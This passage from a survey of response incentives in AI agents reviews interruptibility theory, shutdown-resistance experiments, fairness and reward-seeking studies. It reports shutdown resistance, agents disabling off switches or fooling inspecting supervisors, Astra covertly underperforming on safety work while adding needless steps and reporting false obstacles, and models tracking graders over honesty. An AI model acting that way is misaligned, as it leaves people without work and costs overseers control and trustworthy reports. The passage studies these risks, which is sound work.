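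For models with several decisions, the firmest results concern value of information. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) proves that a graphical test from 2000, by Dennis Nilsson and Steffen Lauritzen, can't be improved, because any variable the test doesn't rule out has value of information in some model with that graph. The proof covers "soluble" diagrams, roughly those in which an analyst can find the best decisions one at a time, starting with the last. The system with the note isn't soluble, because the best way to read the note depends on how the first part writes it, and vice versa. Everitt and colleagues also credit Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim with a 2020 test for material observations when there are several decisions. Neither result settles which variables have response incentives, since a variable can have value of information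 without a response incentive, as altitude does for the pilot with broken sensors.

With several agents, the definition of a response incentive has to change, because one agent's optimal policy depends on what the others do. An analyst would have to replace "every optimal policy" with something like "every equilibrium", and a game can have many equilibria.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing for that trip. If we ignore the time it takes to go out, a trip earns 1 on average without the shutdowns and 0.5 with them. A robot that learns from its rewards will therefore stay inside and sort boxes, although its owners would rather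 have it bring boxes in.

Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to model an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own behaviour, so that it isn't part of the task. At time t the agent follows

$$\mathrm{INT}^{\theta}(\pi) = \theta_t I\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}} + (1-\theta_t I)\,\pi,$$

where π is its own policy and $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$ is what it does when interrupted, such as standing still. I is between 0 and 1 and depends on the situation, for instance on whether someone has pressed the button. The factor $\theta_t$ limits how often an interruption takes effect. It starts below 1 and approaches 1 over time, because an agent that people always stopped at the same place could never learn what lies beyond it. This has a price: early in training, pressing the button sometimes does nothing.

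An agent is *safely interruptible* if the policy π that it learns while being interrupted eventually becomes as good as the best policy for a world with no further interruptions. The policy that earns the most reward while interruptions continue can fail this test. In Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample, an agent can stay in one state for a reward of 0.9 per step, or move to another where it earns 1 per step but people may interrupt it. Each later reward counts half as much as the one before, so staying is worth 1.8 in total, and moving is worth 2 if nobody interrupts. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that takes them into account avoids the state where they happen.

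Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each action, is safely interruptible if it explores enough. A related method called Sarsa isn't, but a simple modification makes it so. They also showed that even an idealised agent that no computer could run, one that learns to act optimally in every deterministic computable environment, can be made safely interruptible. A sufficiently intelligent learner therefore need not come to resist interruption, but this result covers only agents whose designers have built in the interruption scheme.

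*Enter the Matrix* (2017) pointed out that the method prevents the agent from learning about its lost reward only if the limit on interruptions relaxes slowly enough. It instead proposed deceiving an interrupted agent into believing it is still acting and earning reward. That would work only as long as the agent couldn't tell the difference.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended the problem to several agents that learn at once. To see why this is harder, suppose two robots lift crates together and a person stops one of them. The other robot loses its reward too, although nobody overrode its action. If it learns separately, it may learn to avoid the partners that people stop most often.

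### When someone else can change the action

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) puts these cases into a more general model, the modified-action Markov decision process. It adds one element to the standard model, a rule $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ that gives the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the rule carries out whatever the policy chooses. In the modified version, it can also represent a human who overrides dangerous actions, a worn-out motor, or a supervisor who examines the agent's neural network and lets the agent proceed only if satisfied. The rule can depend on the whole policy, including what the agent would do in other states.

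Langlois and Everitt then draw a causal influence diagram in which the rule $P_A$ is upstream of the choice of policy. The learning algorithm may produce different policies under different rules even if it never observes the rule, because the rule affects its training data. An algorithm can learn to avoid interruptions only if its policy responds to $P_A$, so a response incentive here is a warning sign, whereas for a stop command it was desirable. A designer wants the agent's action to change when someone says "stop", but doesn't want the agent's policy to change because people are going to say it.

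A policy that responds to the rule can avoid its interference in two ways. It can steer towards states where the rule interferes less, for example by hiding from the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt call this an adversarial state incentive. It can also change its own form so that the rule doesn't block it, for example by looking harmless to a supervisor who inspects it. They call this an adversarial policy incentive.

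Whether an algorithm learns to do either depends on how it values the next state. Three of the four methods they studied estimate the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s from an equation of the form

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')],$$

where s′ is the next state, γ is the discount on later rewards, and V(s′) is the value the method assigns to s′. The fourth method ignores this structure, tries out whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward.

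For example, a robot might receive a reward of 1 for working. It can go straight to work, or first disable its off switch for a penalty of 0.1. If the switch is still enabled, a supervisor replaces half of the robot's attempts to work with standing still, which earns 0. Rewards are not discounted over time.

| Method | Value of the next state | Going straight to work | Disabling the switch first |
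|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | None; it uses the total reward | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Q-learning | The best action's value | 1 | 0.9 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Average over the actions the policy would choose | 1 | 0.9 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Average over the actions actually carried out | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa leave the switch alone because they overestimate the reward available with it in place. When the supervisor makes the robot stand still, the algorithm records standing still as the action and updates that action's value. It updates the value of working only when the robot actually works, so that value stays at 1 however often the supervisor interrupts.

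Four propositions turn this into general results:

- **Proposition 1.** A policy satisfies the reward-maximisation objective exactly when it is optimal given the interruptions. The objective admits both adversarial incentives.
- **Proposition 2.** The equations behind Q-learning don't contain $P_A$. Their solutions are the optimal policies for a world in which every chosen action is carried out, so the objective admits neither incentive.
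- **Proposition 3.** The same is true of Virtual Sarsa.
- **Proposition 4.** The values in Empirical Sarsa are the true ones, with future interruptions included. But the policy picks its current action as though it were certain to be carried out. The objective therefore admits the state incentive but not the policy incentive.

Langlois and Everitt also proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa reach these solutions if every action is carried out in every state infinitely often. Virtual Sarsa must also gradually stop choosing actions at random. An agent that tries every action may still not meet the first condition, because the supervisor can block some actions every time.

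Empirical Sarsa may have no solution to converge to. In one counterexample, the first action has a value of 2. The second has a higher value unless the agent always chooses it, in which case the supervisor substitutes a bad action and the value drops to −0.8. The agent should therefore always choose the second action if it doesn't already, and switch back to the first if it does.

These results change the earlier analysis of a cut-off that bypasses the agent. Under objective (a), which rewards continuing, an optimal agent gains by disabling the cut-off in advance. A Q-learning agent with the same reward would not disable it for that gain if the cut-off works by overriding the agent's actions. It also wouldn't stop of its own accord, so stopping it would depend entirely on the override working. Under objective (b), which rewards matching the command, a Q-learning agent can still learn to respond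 to the command if the command is part of the state it sees. A designer can therefore build an agent that responds to the command but not to the rule for interruptions.

### Results in small environments

Langlois and Everitt tested the four methods in simulated environments, using an evolution strategy to maximise reward. In one environment, the agent chooses between doing a task in reality and doing it in a simulation, but 10% of the time it ends up in the one it didn't choose. Doing the task properly earns 2 in reality and 0 in simulation, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 3 in reality and 1 in simulation. Before a real task, the supervisor checks what the agent's policy would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

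| Method | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Does the task properly | Exploits | 2.7 |

Each method produced the same policy in all 100 of its training runs, and the expected rewards follow from the rules of the environment. An agent that chose reality and always did the task properly would have an expected reward of 1.8. The first three methods began with roughly this behaviour because of how they broke ties, then learned policies with lower expected rewards.

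The evolution strategy got the most reward by behaving well only where the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates until it can safely stop. They argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be the best choices here despite their low reward, because the supervisor catches them every time and so discovers that the reward is flawed.

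The other two main tests came from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple safety environments. In one, an agent has to reach a goal but may be stopped unless it first disables its off switch. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves become random. Langlois and Everitt made small changes to both, such as shrinking the whisky grid. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not disable the switch but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

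A method that ignores changes to its actions ignores all of them, whether a supervisor or whisky causes them. Designers can get the right behaviour in both cases by choosing what the algorithm records. If it records the move the drunken agent chose instead of the one it made, Q-learning treats the randomness as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. This works only if the change depends solely on the current state and what the policy does there, so it wouldn't work for a supervisor who checks the policy in simulation.

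Whether an algorithm leaves the switch alone depends on whether its equations include the interruptions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* instead explained the difference by whether the algorithm is "off-policy", meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another. Q-learning is off-policy and Sarsa is on-policy, but Virtual Sarsa is also on-policy and leaves the switch alone. Some of Virtual Sarsa's runs did fluctuate, which Langlois and Everitt attributed to a fixed learning rate.

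A further experiment isolates the policy incentive. The agent has three actions, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the rule makes an action less likely the more the policy favours it. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa chose the highest-reward action every time and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to favour the worst action and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that adjusts a policy directly towards actions that led to high reward, averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left REINFORCE's behaviour for later work.

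That gap matters for language models because developers usually train them with policy-gradient methods. The convergence proofs also assume a table with a separate entry for every state and action, which no large model has. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how a language model treats interruption.

### The shutdown experiments of 2025

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model was told that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

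The models had instructions to finish the problems but, in this version, none to accept a shutdown. When the user's message also told them to allow it, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the message added that they should allow shutdown even if it interfered with the task. It fell to 2% only when the message said that shutdown had priority over every other instruction.

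Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argued that the models simply didn't know which of two instructions took priority. The team rebuilt the set-up and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. Under their stricter measure, a model complied only if it immediately took the step that led to shutdown, so even submitting its answers early counted as non-compliance.

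| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come; comply with it | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before all other instructions, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs each. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a one-week replication on o4-mini, found about 15% resistance with Palisade's original prompts, compared with the 23% Palisade had reported. With prompts modelled on Google DeepMind's, it found none in 100 runs.

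The fourth condition is the most informative about self-preservation, since a model with a preference for survival should resist most when it is about to be replaced. But Google DeepMind's team says the models may not have believed the threat. In 89% of the cases where Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The team concludes that this set-up is too sensitive to wording to show whether models have a mild preference for survival.

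A critic commenting on the post objected that "ambiguity" was the wrong explanation. In the critic's view, the models reason that a shutdown would prevent them from finishing, and a clear instruction outweighs that reasoning without removing it. If so, developers can fix the cases they think of, but they can't write an instruction for every case. A member of the team replied that reasoning about one assigned task is different from a general tendency to avoid shutdown, and that the experiment gives no evidence of such a tendency.

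The two sides disagree less about these results than about what will happen with longer tasks. Both accounts are consistent with the earlier example, in which the agent gets w for continuing and 1 for matching the command. A clearer instruction could make obeying worth more than w, and moving the shutdown to the end of the task makes w zero. The agent complies in both cases, so we can't infer from its compliance how large w was before.

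*Revisiting the shutdown problem* gives several reasons not to infer much about catastrophic risk from Palisade's results: Palisade used only one task, the task was harmless, most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one model, and even clearer instructions removed that resistance. These are good reasons to be cautious about drawing conclusions about future systems, but they are less reassuring about ordinary use, where people often give unclear instructions.

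### The experiments of 2026

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested how agents respond to requests from the computer they are working on. Each agent was running a routine health check of a server when a notice to halt arrived after its first or second command. The two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, never stopped in 40 runs. After the notice, they ran about two and a half more commands on average, most of the remaining work.

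The position of the notice affected only whether the models mentioned it. They mentioned it in none of 20 runs when it was at the end of a command's output, and in all 20 when it was a message in the conversation. If we count the final message as part of the decision, the models responded to the notice in the second case, because it changed what they wrote, but they still ran the remaining checks. A tester therefore has to decide which of a model's outputs count as D before measuring a response.

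Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs in the same set-up, so the failure isn't common to all models. Requests not to start work were more effective. Among agents that received such a notice on connecting, between 55% and 100% withdrew, depending on which of the four commercial models was used. In a small test, GPT-4o's withdrawals fell from five in five to one in five when it was told that the owner had authorised the work, and this may well have been the right reaction.

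Munirathinam also tested a program outside the model that ended the run when the notice appeared. It stopped all 120 runs across six models, compared with 23% when stopping was left to the models. The general reason, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), is that a model treats any instruction as one more consideration, while its output has effects only through the program that runs it.

The broadest test so far is *ShutdownMod*, from October 2026. It inserted a request to stop into recorded work sessions and recorded what the model did next. It used seven models, six wordings of the request and ten positions in each of 150 sessions, for 63,000 tests in all. The sessions came from two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations.

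When the models could also check whether a request carried a trusted operator's signature, they failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 each failed to comply in at most 0.3% of tests on all three.

The signature matters because a model that stops at every request lets an attacker stop it. In a separate experiment without the check, the researchers hid a stop request in files and query results that the models read while working. Stopping was the wrong response in these 32 tests. The table compares the results on Terminal-Bench.

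| Model | Ignored a genuine request, with the check | Ignored a genuine request, no check | Stopped for a planted request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

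Without the check, a model has to guess from context who wrote the request. Models that ignored fewer genuine requests tended to follow more planted ones. In causal terms, the text the model reads can come from either the operator's command or an attacker, and the model can respond to one without the other only if it observes something that distinguishes them, such as a signature.

Doubt about the sender doesn't explain all the failures to comply. On SWE-chat, 61% of them came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid. Models that gave a reason often said that the task came first or was nearly finished. When Kimi K3 was warned that the token budget was almost used up and ordered to stop, it tried to finish faster. Stated reasons may not be the actual causes, and on SWE-bench about half of the failures came with no stated reason.

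Failure rates also varied with the timing and wording of the interruption. DeepSeek's failure rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% near the start of a session to 6.1% near the end, while Qwen's on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9%. On SWE-chat, Qwen ignored 18.2% of plain requests to stop, three times its average there. A test that used one wording at one point in the session could easily have missed these differences.

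Low rates in *ShutdownMod* don't establish obedience in Carey and Everitt's sense, which requires that the system and everything it has set running actually shut down. The tests record only the model's reply to a request in a replayed session. They also start after the request has arrived, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score. That agent would fail the vigilance condition, which no test of replies to a command can check. The tests also don't cover orders to stop other systems, although *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported research in which models schemed to prevent other models from being shut down.

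### From a measured response to an incentive

To show that a model responds to a command, a tester would ideally rerun the same decision with only the command changed. Most experiments only compare rates over many runs, but that can be enough. If D = 0 means stopping, then

$$P(D_{H=0} \neq D) \;\geq\; \big|\,P(D_{H=0}=0) - P(D=0)\,\big|.$$

A model that stops in 80% of runs with a stop command and never stops without it responds to the command in at least 80% of circumstances. Equal stopping rates with and without the command don't show that the model ignores it, because the command could make the model stop in some circumstances and continue in others where it would have stopped.

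Observing that a model responds to a command is only weak evidence of a response incentive, which exists only if *every* optimal policy responds. If we knew that a model was optimal and it ignored the command in all circumstances, we could rule out the incentive, but if it obeyed, another optimal policy might still ignore the command.

We also can't assume that today's language models are optimal. A model first learns to predict text, then trains on examples of good answers, people's ratings and the results of tasks, and nobody has shown that the trained model is optimal for any one objective. The instructions in a prompt are observations, not the model's objective, and the experiments of 2025 mainly show how strongly models respond to them. A model might ignore a stop command because it hasn't learned to obey, even though it has an incentive to, or it might obey only out of old habit.

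Testing the same model at several stages of training would help separate these cases. If compliance fell steadily during training on task rewards while the prompts stayed the same, that would suggest the reward favours continuing, though it would not prove what an optimal policy does. Another approach is to start from a known goal. *ShutdownMod* proposes running its tests on models that developers have deliberately trained to be misaligned, since so far it has tested only goals that a model receives in its instructions.

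## Responses that should be absent

Designers want an agent to respond to a stop command but not to certain other variables. A university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades, for example, does not want the predictions to depend on race. Everitt and colleagues prove that a response incentive on such a variable makes every optimal policy unfair in a sense that Matt Kusner and colleagues defined in 2017.

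### Counterfactual fairness

A decision about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person's sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, been different. To state this for a policy, let A be the attribute and o the values of everything the agent observes. The policy is counterfactually fair if

$$P(D_{a'} = d \mid o, a) = P(D = d \mid o, a)$$

for every decision d, all values a and a′ of the attribute, and every o that can occur together with a. The right-hand side describes how the agent treats people who have attribute a and look like o to it. The left-hand side describes how it would have treated the same people if someone had set their attribute to a′. That change can alter what the agent observes, so hiding the attribute from the agent does not guarantee fairness.

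By Theorem 14 of the paper, A has a response incentive if and only if no optimal policy is counterfactually fair with respect to A.

The theorem needs a proof because counterfactual fairness concerns the probability of a decision, while a response is a change of decision in fixed circumstances. Suppose an agent tosses a coin for each applicant, and admits members of one group on heads and members of the other on tails. Changing an applicant's group without changing the toss would reverse the decision, so the policy responds to the group. But each applicant would have an even chance of admission in either group, so the policy is counterfactually fair.

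If some optimal policy does not respond to A, changing A never changes its decisions, so it is fair. To prove the converse, Everitt and colleagues start from a fair optimal policy and remove its randomness. They list the possible decisions in some order, and the new policy always takes the first one that the old policy might have taken. The new policy is still optimal, because an optimal policy randomises only between equally good decisions. Since the old policy was fair, changing A should not change which decisions it might have taken, so the new policy picks the same one. For example, the coin-tossing agent becomes an agent that admits everybody.

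That last step needs two assumptions that the paper does not state: the attribute has no causes in the diagram, and each of its values sometimes occurs. Without them the theorem can fail. Suppose a person's region is 0 or 1 and their religion always has the same number. A referee tosses a coin, which the agent sees if either number is 1. In region 1 the agent earns 1 for matching the coin, and in region 0 it earns nothing whatever it does. Every optimal policy copies the coin when it is visible. In region 0 the agent can decide by tossing its own coin. This policy is fair because changing the person's religion to 1 would make the agent copy the referee's coin instead, which leaves the odds even, and changing the religion in region 1 has no effect. But whatever the agent decides in region 0, the referee's coin could have landed the other way, and then changing the religion to 1 would change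 the decision. Every optimal policy therefore responds to religion, although at least one is fair.

### The grade-prediction example

Race meets both assumptions in the university example. As before, race affects grades only through the school a person attends. The model's inputs include each applicant's high school and gender, but not their race. Gender has no effect on schooling or grades.

Kusner and colleagues showed that a decision can be counterfactually unfair only with respect to an attribute upstream of it. Race and gender are both upstream, so an unfair policy is possible for either. The graphical test for response incentives deletes the link from gender, because gender carries no information about grades, but keeps the link from high school. The model may therefore have an incentive to be unfair with respect to race, but it has none with respect to gender.

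For example, suppose two racial groups apply in equal numbers, and 80% of group 1 but 20% of group 2 attended a strong school. Graduates of the strong school get high grades 80% of the time, and graduates of the weak school 40% of the time. The model predicts "high" or "low" and receives a reward of 1 when it is right. Its only optimal policy is to predict "high" for the strong school and "low" for the weak one, which is right 70% of the time.

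The model predicts "low" for every member of group 2 who went to the weak school. Had they belonged to group 1, between 75% and 100% of them would have gone to the strong school, and the model would have predicted "high" for them. The exact share depends on the functions in the causal model, as with the two lawns.

Everitt and colleagues suggest removing high school from the inputs, so that no policy, optimal or not, can respond to race. In the numerical example, the model then does best by predicting "high" for everyone, which lowers its accuracy from 70% to 60% overall, from 76% to 72% for group 1, and from 64% to 48% for group 2. All the remaining errors are overestimates, which may help applicants from group 2, but a university can't choose between applicants who all get the same prediction. It would need other inputs that predict grades but are unaffected by race.

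### Acceptable paths and proxies

The university might object that the school's influence is legitimate. If a weak school leaves its pupils less prepared, the prediction should reflect this, and ignoring it may lead the university to admit people to courses they will fail. A critic could reply that unequal schooling is how the disadvantage arises. The diagram can't be used to settle this disagreement, but counterfactual fairness by default treats race's effect through the school as unfair, as the critic does, because it counts every path from race to the decision.

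Path-specific definitions of fairness let the designer choose which paths from race to the prediction count as unfair. Suppose the model's inputs also include each applicant's surname, which is affected by race but doesn't affect grades. We can keep the applicant's school fixed and replace the surname with the one they would have had in the other group. If the prediction changes, race influences it through the surname. A university could forbid this influence but allow influence through the school. As long as the school is also an input, the surname adds no information about the grade, so the model has no incentive to use the forbidden path.

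Everitt and colleagues leave to future work a test for incentives along individual paths. They mention that Razieh Nabi, Daniel Malinsky and Ilya Shpitser showed in 2019 how to choose the best policy subject to limits on path-specific effects, assuming the decision-maker remembers all past events.

If the university removes high school from the inputs, the surname becomes a problem because it acts as a proxy. It helps to predict grades by revealing race, which is related to schooling. If the surname indicates the right group for 95% of applicants, the model does best by predicting "low" for surnames typical of group 2. This raises its accuracy only from 60% to 60.8%, but that is enough to make every optimal policy unfair. If the surname is right for only 90%, an applicant with a group 2 surname still has a 50.4% chance of a high grade, so the model predicts "high" for everyone and the response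 incentive disappears, even though the diagram is the same.

Checking the value of information can reveal this risk in advance. With high school removed, knowing race would raise the model's accuracy from 60% to 62%, so any input that reveals race accurately enough will be useful too. Everitt and colleagues recommend the analysis for this purpose because a model often gains access to a sensitive attribute through correlations its designers did not anticipate.

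Counterfactual fairness does not rule out every proxy. Suppose surname and race both depend on ancestry, and neither affects the other. Changing only a person's race then changes neither the surname nor the prediction. The policy is counterfactually fair with respect to race, even though it predicts "high" for most of group 1 and "low" for most of group 2. A designer who objects to that difference needs another definition of fairness. The same incentive analysis applies to any definition, because we can ask whether every optimal policy violates it.

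An intervention on race is also hard to define. It could change only a person's appearance, or also their family, their neighbourhood and how teachers had treated them, and each choice gives a different diagram.

### Matched pairs

Interventions are easier on a trained language model, because a tester can change its input and run it again. The tester writes two versions of a task that differ only in one variable X, such as the stated purpose of the work, and compares how often the model shows some behaviour in each. The two versions correspond to do(X = x) and do(X = x′). As with the shutdown experiments, the difference between the two rates is a lower bound on how often changing X alters the behaviour, so equal rates do not prove that the model doesn't respond to X.

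In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli reports a simple experiment of this type by Manodeep Ray, Vivek Srivastava and colleagues. They gave ten language models everyday dilemmas and a rule that required setting aside some value, such as sympathy. They told the models in one version that nobody would monitor the answers, and in another that somebody might. Averaged over 32 values, compliance with the rule differed between the two versions by about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. The gap also varied by value, but the rule was worded differently for each value, so the researchers could not fully separate the two effects.

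Experiments like this measure a response, not a response incentive. The studies below do not use the concept of a response incentive, so applying it to their results is an interpretation.

### The grader's wishes

Developers often train language models with rewards from a grader, which may be another model or an automatic check. A model may learn to do what the grader rewards instead of what the developers wanted. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that this is difficult to detect because a model that has learned to follow the grader behaves identically to one that has learned the intended behaviour whenever the grader rewards that behaviour.

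The incentives here resemble those of the agent with two screens that always agree. If the grader always rewards doing what the user asked, one optimal policy responds only to the request and another responds only to what the grader rewards, so neither variable has a response incentive by itself. If the grader sometimes rewards something else, and the model can tell when, only policies that respond to what the grader rewards are optimal. That variable then has a response incentive, and the model has a reason to depart from the user's request when the two conflict.

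Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe a model in training that answered "4" when asked for a random odd number. The prompt contained apparently stray data revealing that the grader rewarded even numbers. A single case like this is suggestive, but prompts are an unreliable way to change a model's beliefs about its grader, because models can be suspicious of their contents.

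The team therefore trained the belief into the model, with synthetic papers, news articles and textbooks that treated it as true. In one copy of the model, the documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. In a second copy, the preferences were the other way round. The measure is the *grader gap*:

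$$\text{rate of comprehensions in copy 1} - \text{rate of comprehensions in copy 2}.$$

If the model sides with the grader 70% of the time and with the user 30% of the time, the gap is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

To rule out other explanations, both copies read about both styles, and the user's preference is explicitly the opposite of the grader's. A model that had read only that graders like comprehensions might write more of them because it inferred that users like them too, or because the documents had brought comprehensions to mind. However, the design would miss a model that responded to both parties by following each half the time, because its gap would be zero.

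Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several stages of a single capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They set the grader against the user, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation. On three neutral matters of coding style, the grader gap tended to grow as training progressed. The gaps stayed small when they set the other parties against each other, so the model had not simply become more deferential to everyone.

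The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, and then can't complete the task without it. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. At the late stage, the model's honesty depended far more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or completing the task. Such a model could pass an honesty test because it thinks the test rewards honesty.

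Two checks support the measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its rewards, which raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed much less in a similar version of Kimi K2.5, which fits Redwood's view that this model had learned the habit less thoroughly. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the flattered party each time.

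They define reward-seeking as the "causal sensitivity" of behaviour to beliefs about what the grader prefers, which is close to the definition of a response. But that definition keeps the policy fixed, and the two copies have different weights, so strictly speaking they are two policies. The definitions match only if we treat the belief as a variable inside the model and assume that the extra training changed nothing else that matters. The matched documents make this assumption more plausible but can't guarantee it.

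### The stated purpose of the work

In August 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra often got stuck on safety research. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported nonexistent obstacles. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's study of the problem, describes the test that followed. The researchers made two versions of each coding task, one that looked like safety research and one that looked like capabilities research. The versions had the same technical content and differed only in variable and function names, comments and documentation.

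Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. Since the code was otherwise the same, the apparent purpose must have changed the result for at least 6% of the items. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored almost the same on both versions.

Some responses to the purpose of a task are acceptable. A model may have good reason to refuse to help train another model to evade its monitors, as long as it says so. As with race and schooling, whether a response is acceptable may depend on the path. OpenAI accepts the path from the purpose to an open refusal, but not the path to quietly doing less. When the researchers excluded the runs in which Astra openly refused, a gap of 5 points remained, so open refusals account for little of the difference.

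They also excluded runs in which the model's written reasoning included a decision to withhold help without saying so, which left a gap of 4.7 points. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only when they excluded every run with even a brief ethical doubt. This suggests that doubts about the work are involved, but it doesn't establish that they cause the drop. The framing causes some of the doubts, so after runs with doubts are excluded, the two sets of runs are no longer matched. The runs that remain in the safety version may come from less sensitive tasks, on which Astra would have worked normally anyway.

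OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Consistent with this, an instruction to be careful widened the performance gap by half. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, collects reactions from researchers. One OpenAI employee thought that the model was uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to break rules, and wasn't pursuing a grand scheme. The researcher Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would tell the user that it didn't want to help. Both can be right. Whatever the motive, a researcher who can't tell that the model is holding back may conclude that a safety technique doesn't work.

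The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, so the rewards may have encouraged it. OpenAI found that one grader, in certain tests, scored covertly withholding help higher than refusing openly or doing the whole task. If rewards like that had applied mainly to safety work, every policy that maximised them would have treated the two kinds of task differently, and the stated purpose would have had a response incentive. But OpenAI could not establish that this grader caused the behaviour. It also found that subtracting the changes one training dataset had made to the model's weights eliminated the gap, although the dataset alone did not explain the behaviour either.

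Earlier models showed reluctance more openly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research in four models, but two of them frequently refused to take part in such research.

### The signs of a test

Testers would also like models to behave the same way whether or not a situation looks like a test. A model can do this even if it notices the signs of a test, as long as those signs affect only what it believes about its situation and not what it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls noticing the signs "evaluation awareness" and not responding to them "evaluation invariance".

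Awareness of being tested is now very common. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make them possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show whether the model would have acted differently in the same situation without the signs of a test.

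Conversely, a model may respond to being tested without writing anything about the test. In the institute's experiments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing can presumably also recognise a test without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues similarly distinguish reward-seeking from "metagaming", which is reasoning about oversight or feedback that lies outside the story of the task. A model may metagame without seeking reward, by reasoning about its graders and then ignoring what they want.

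Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring a response. As cheema describes it, an investigator uses tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge then scores whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. The judge found this in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But the score relies on interpreting one run at a time, not on comparing two versions of the same situation. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the change in behaviour.

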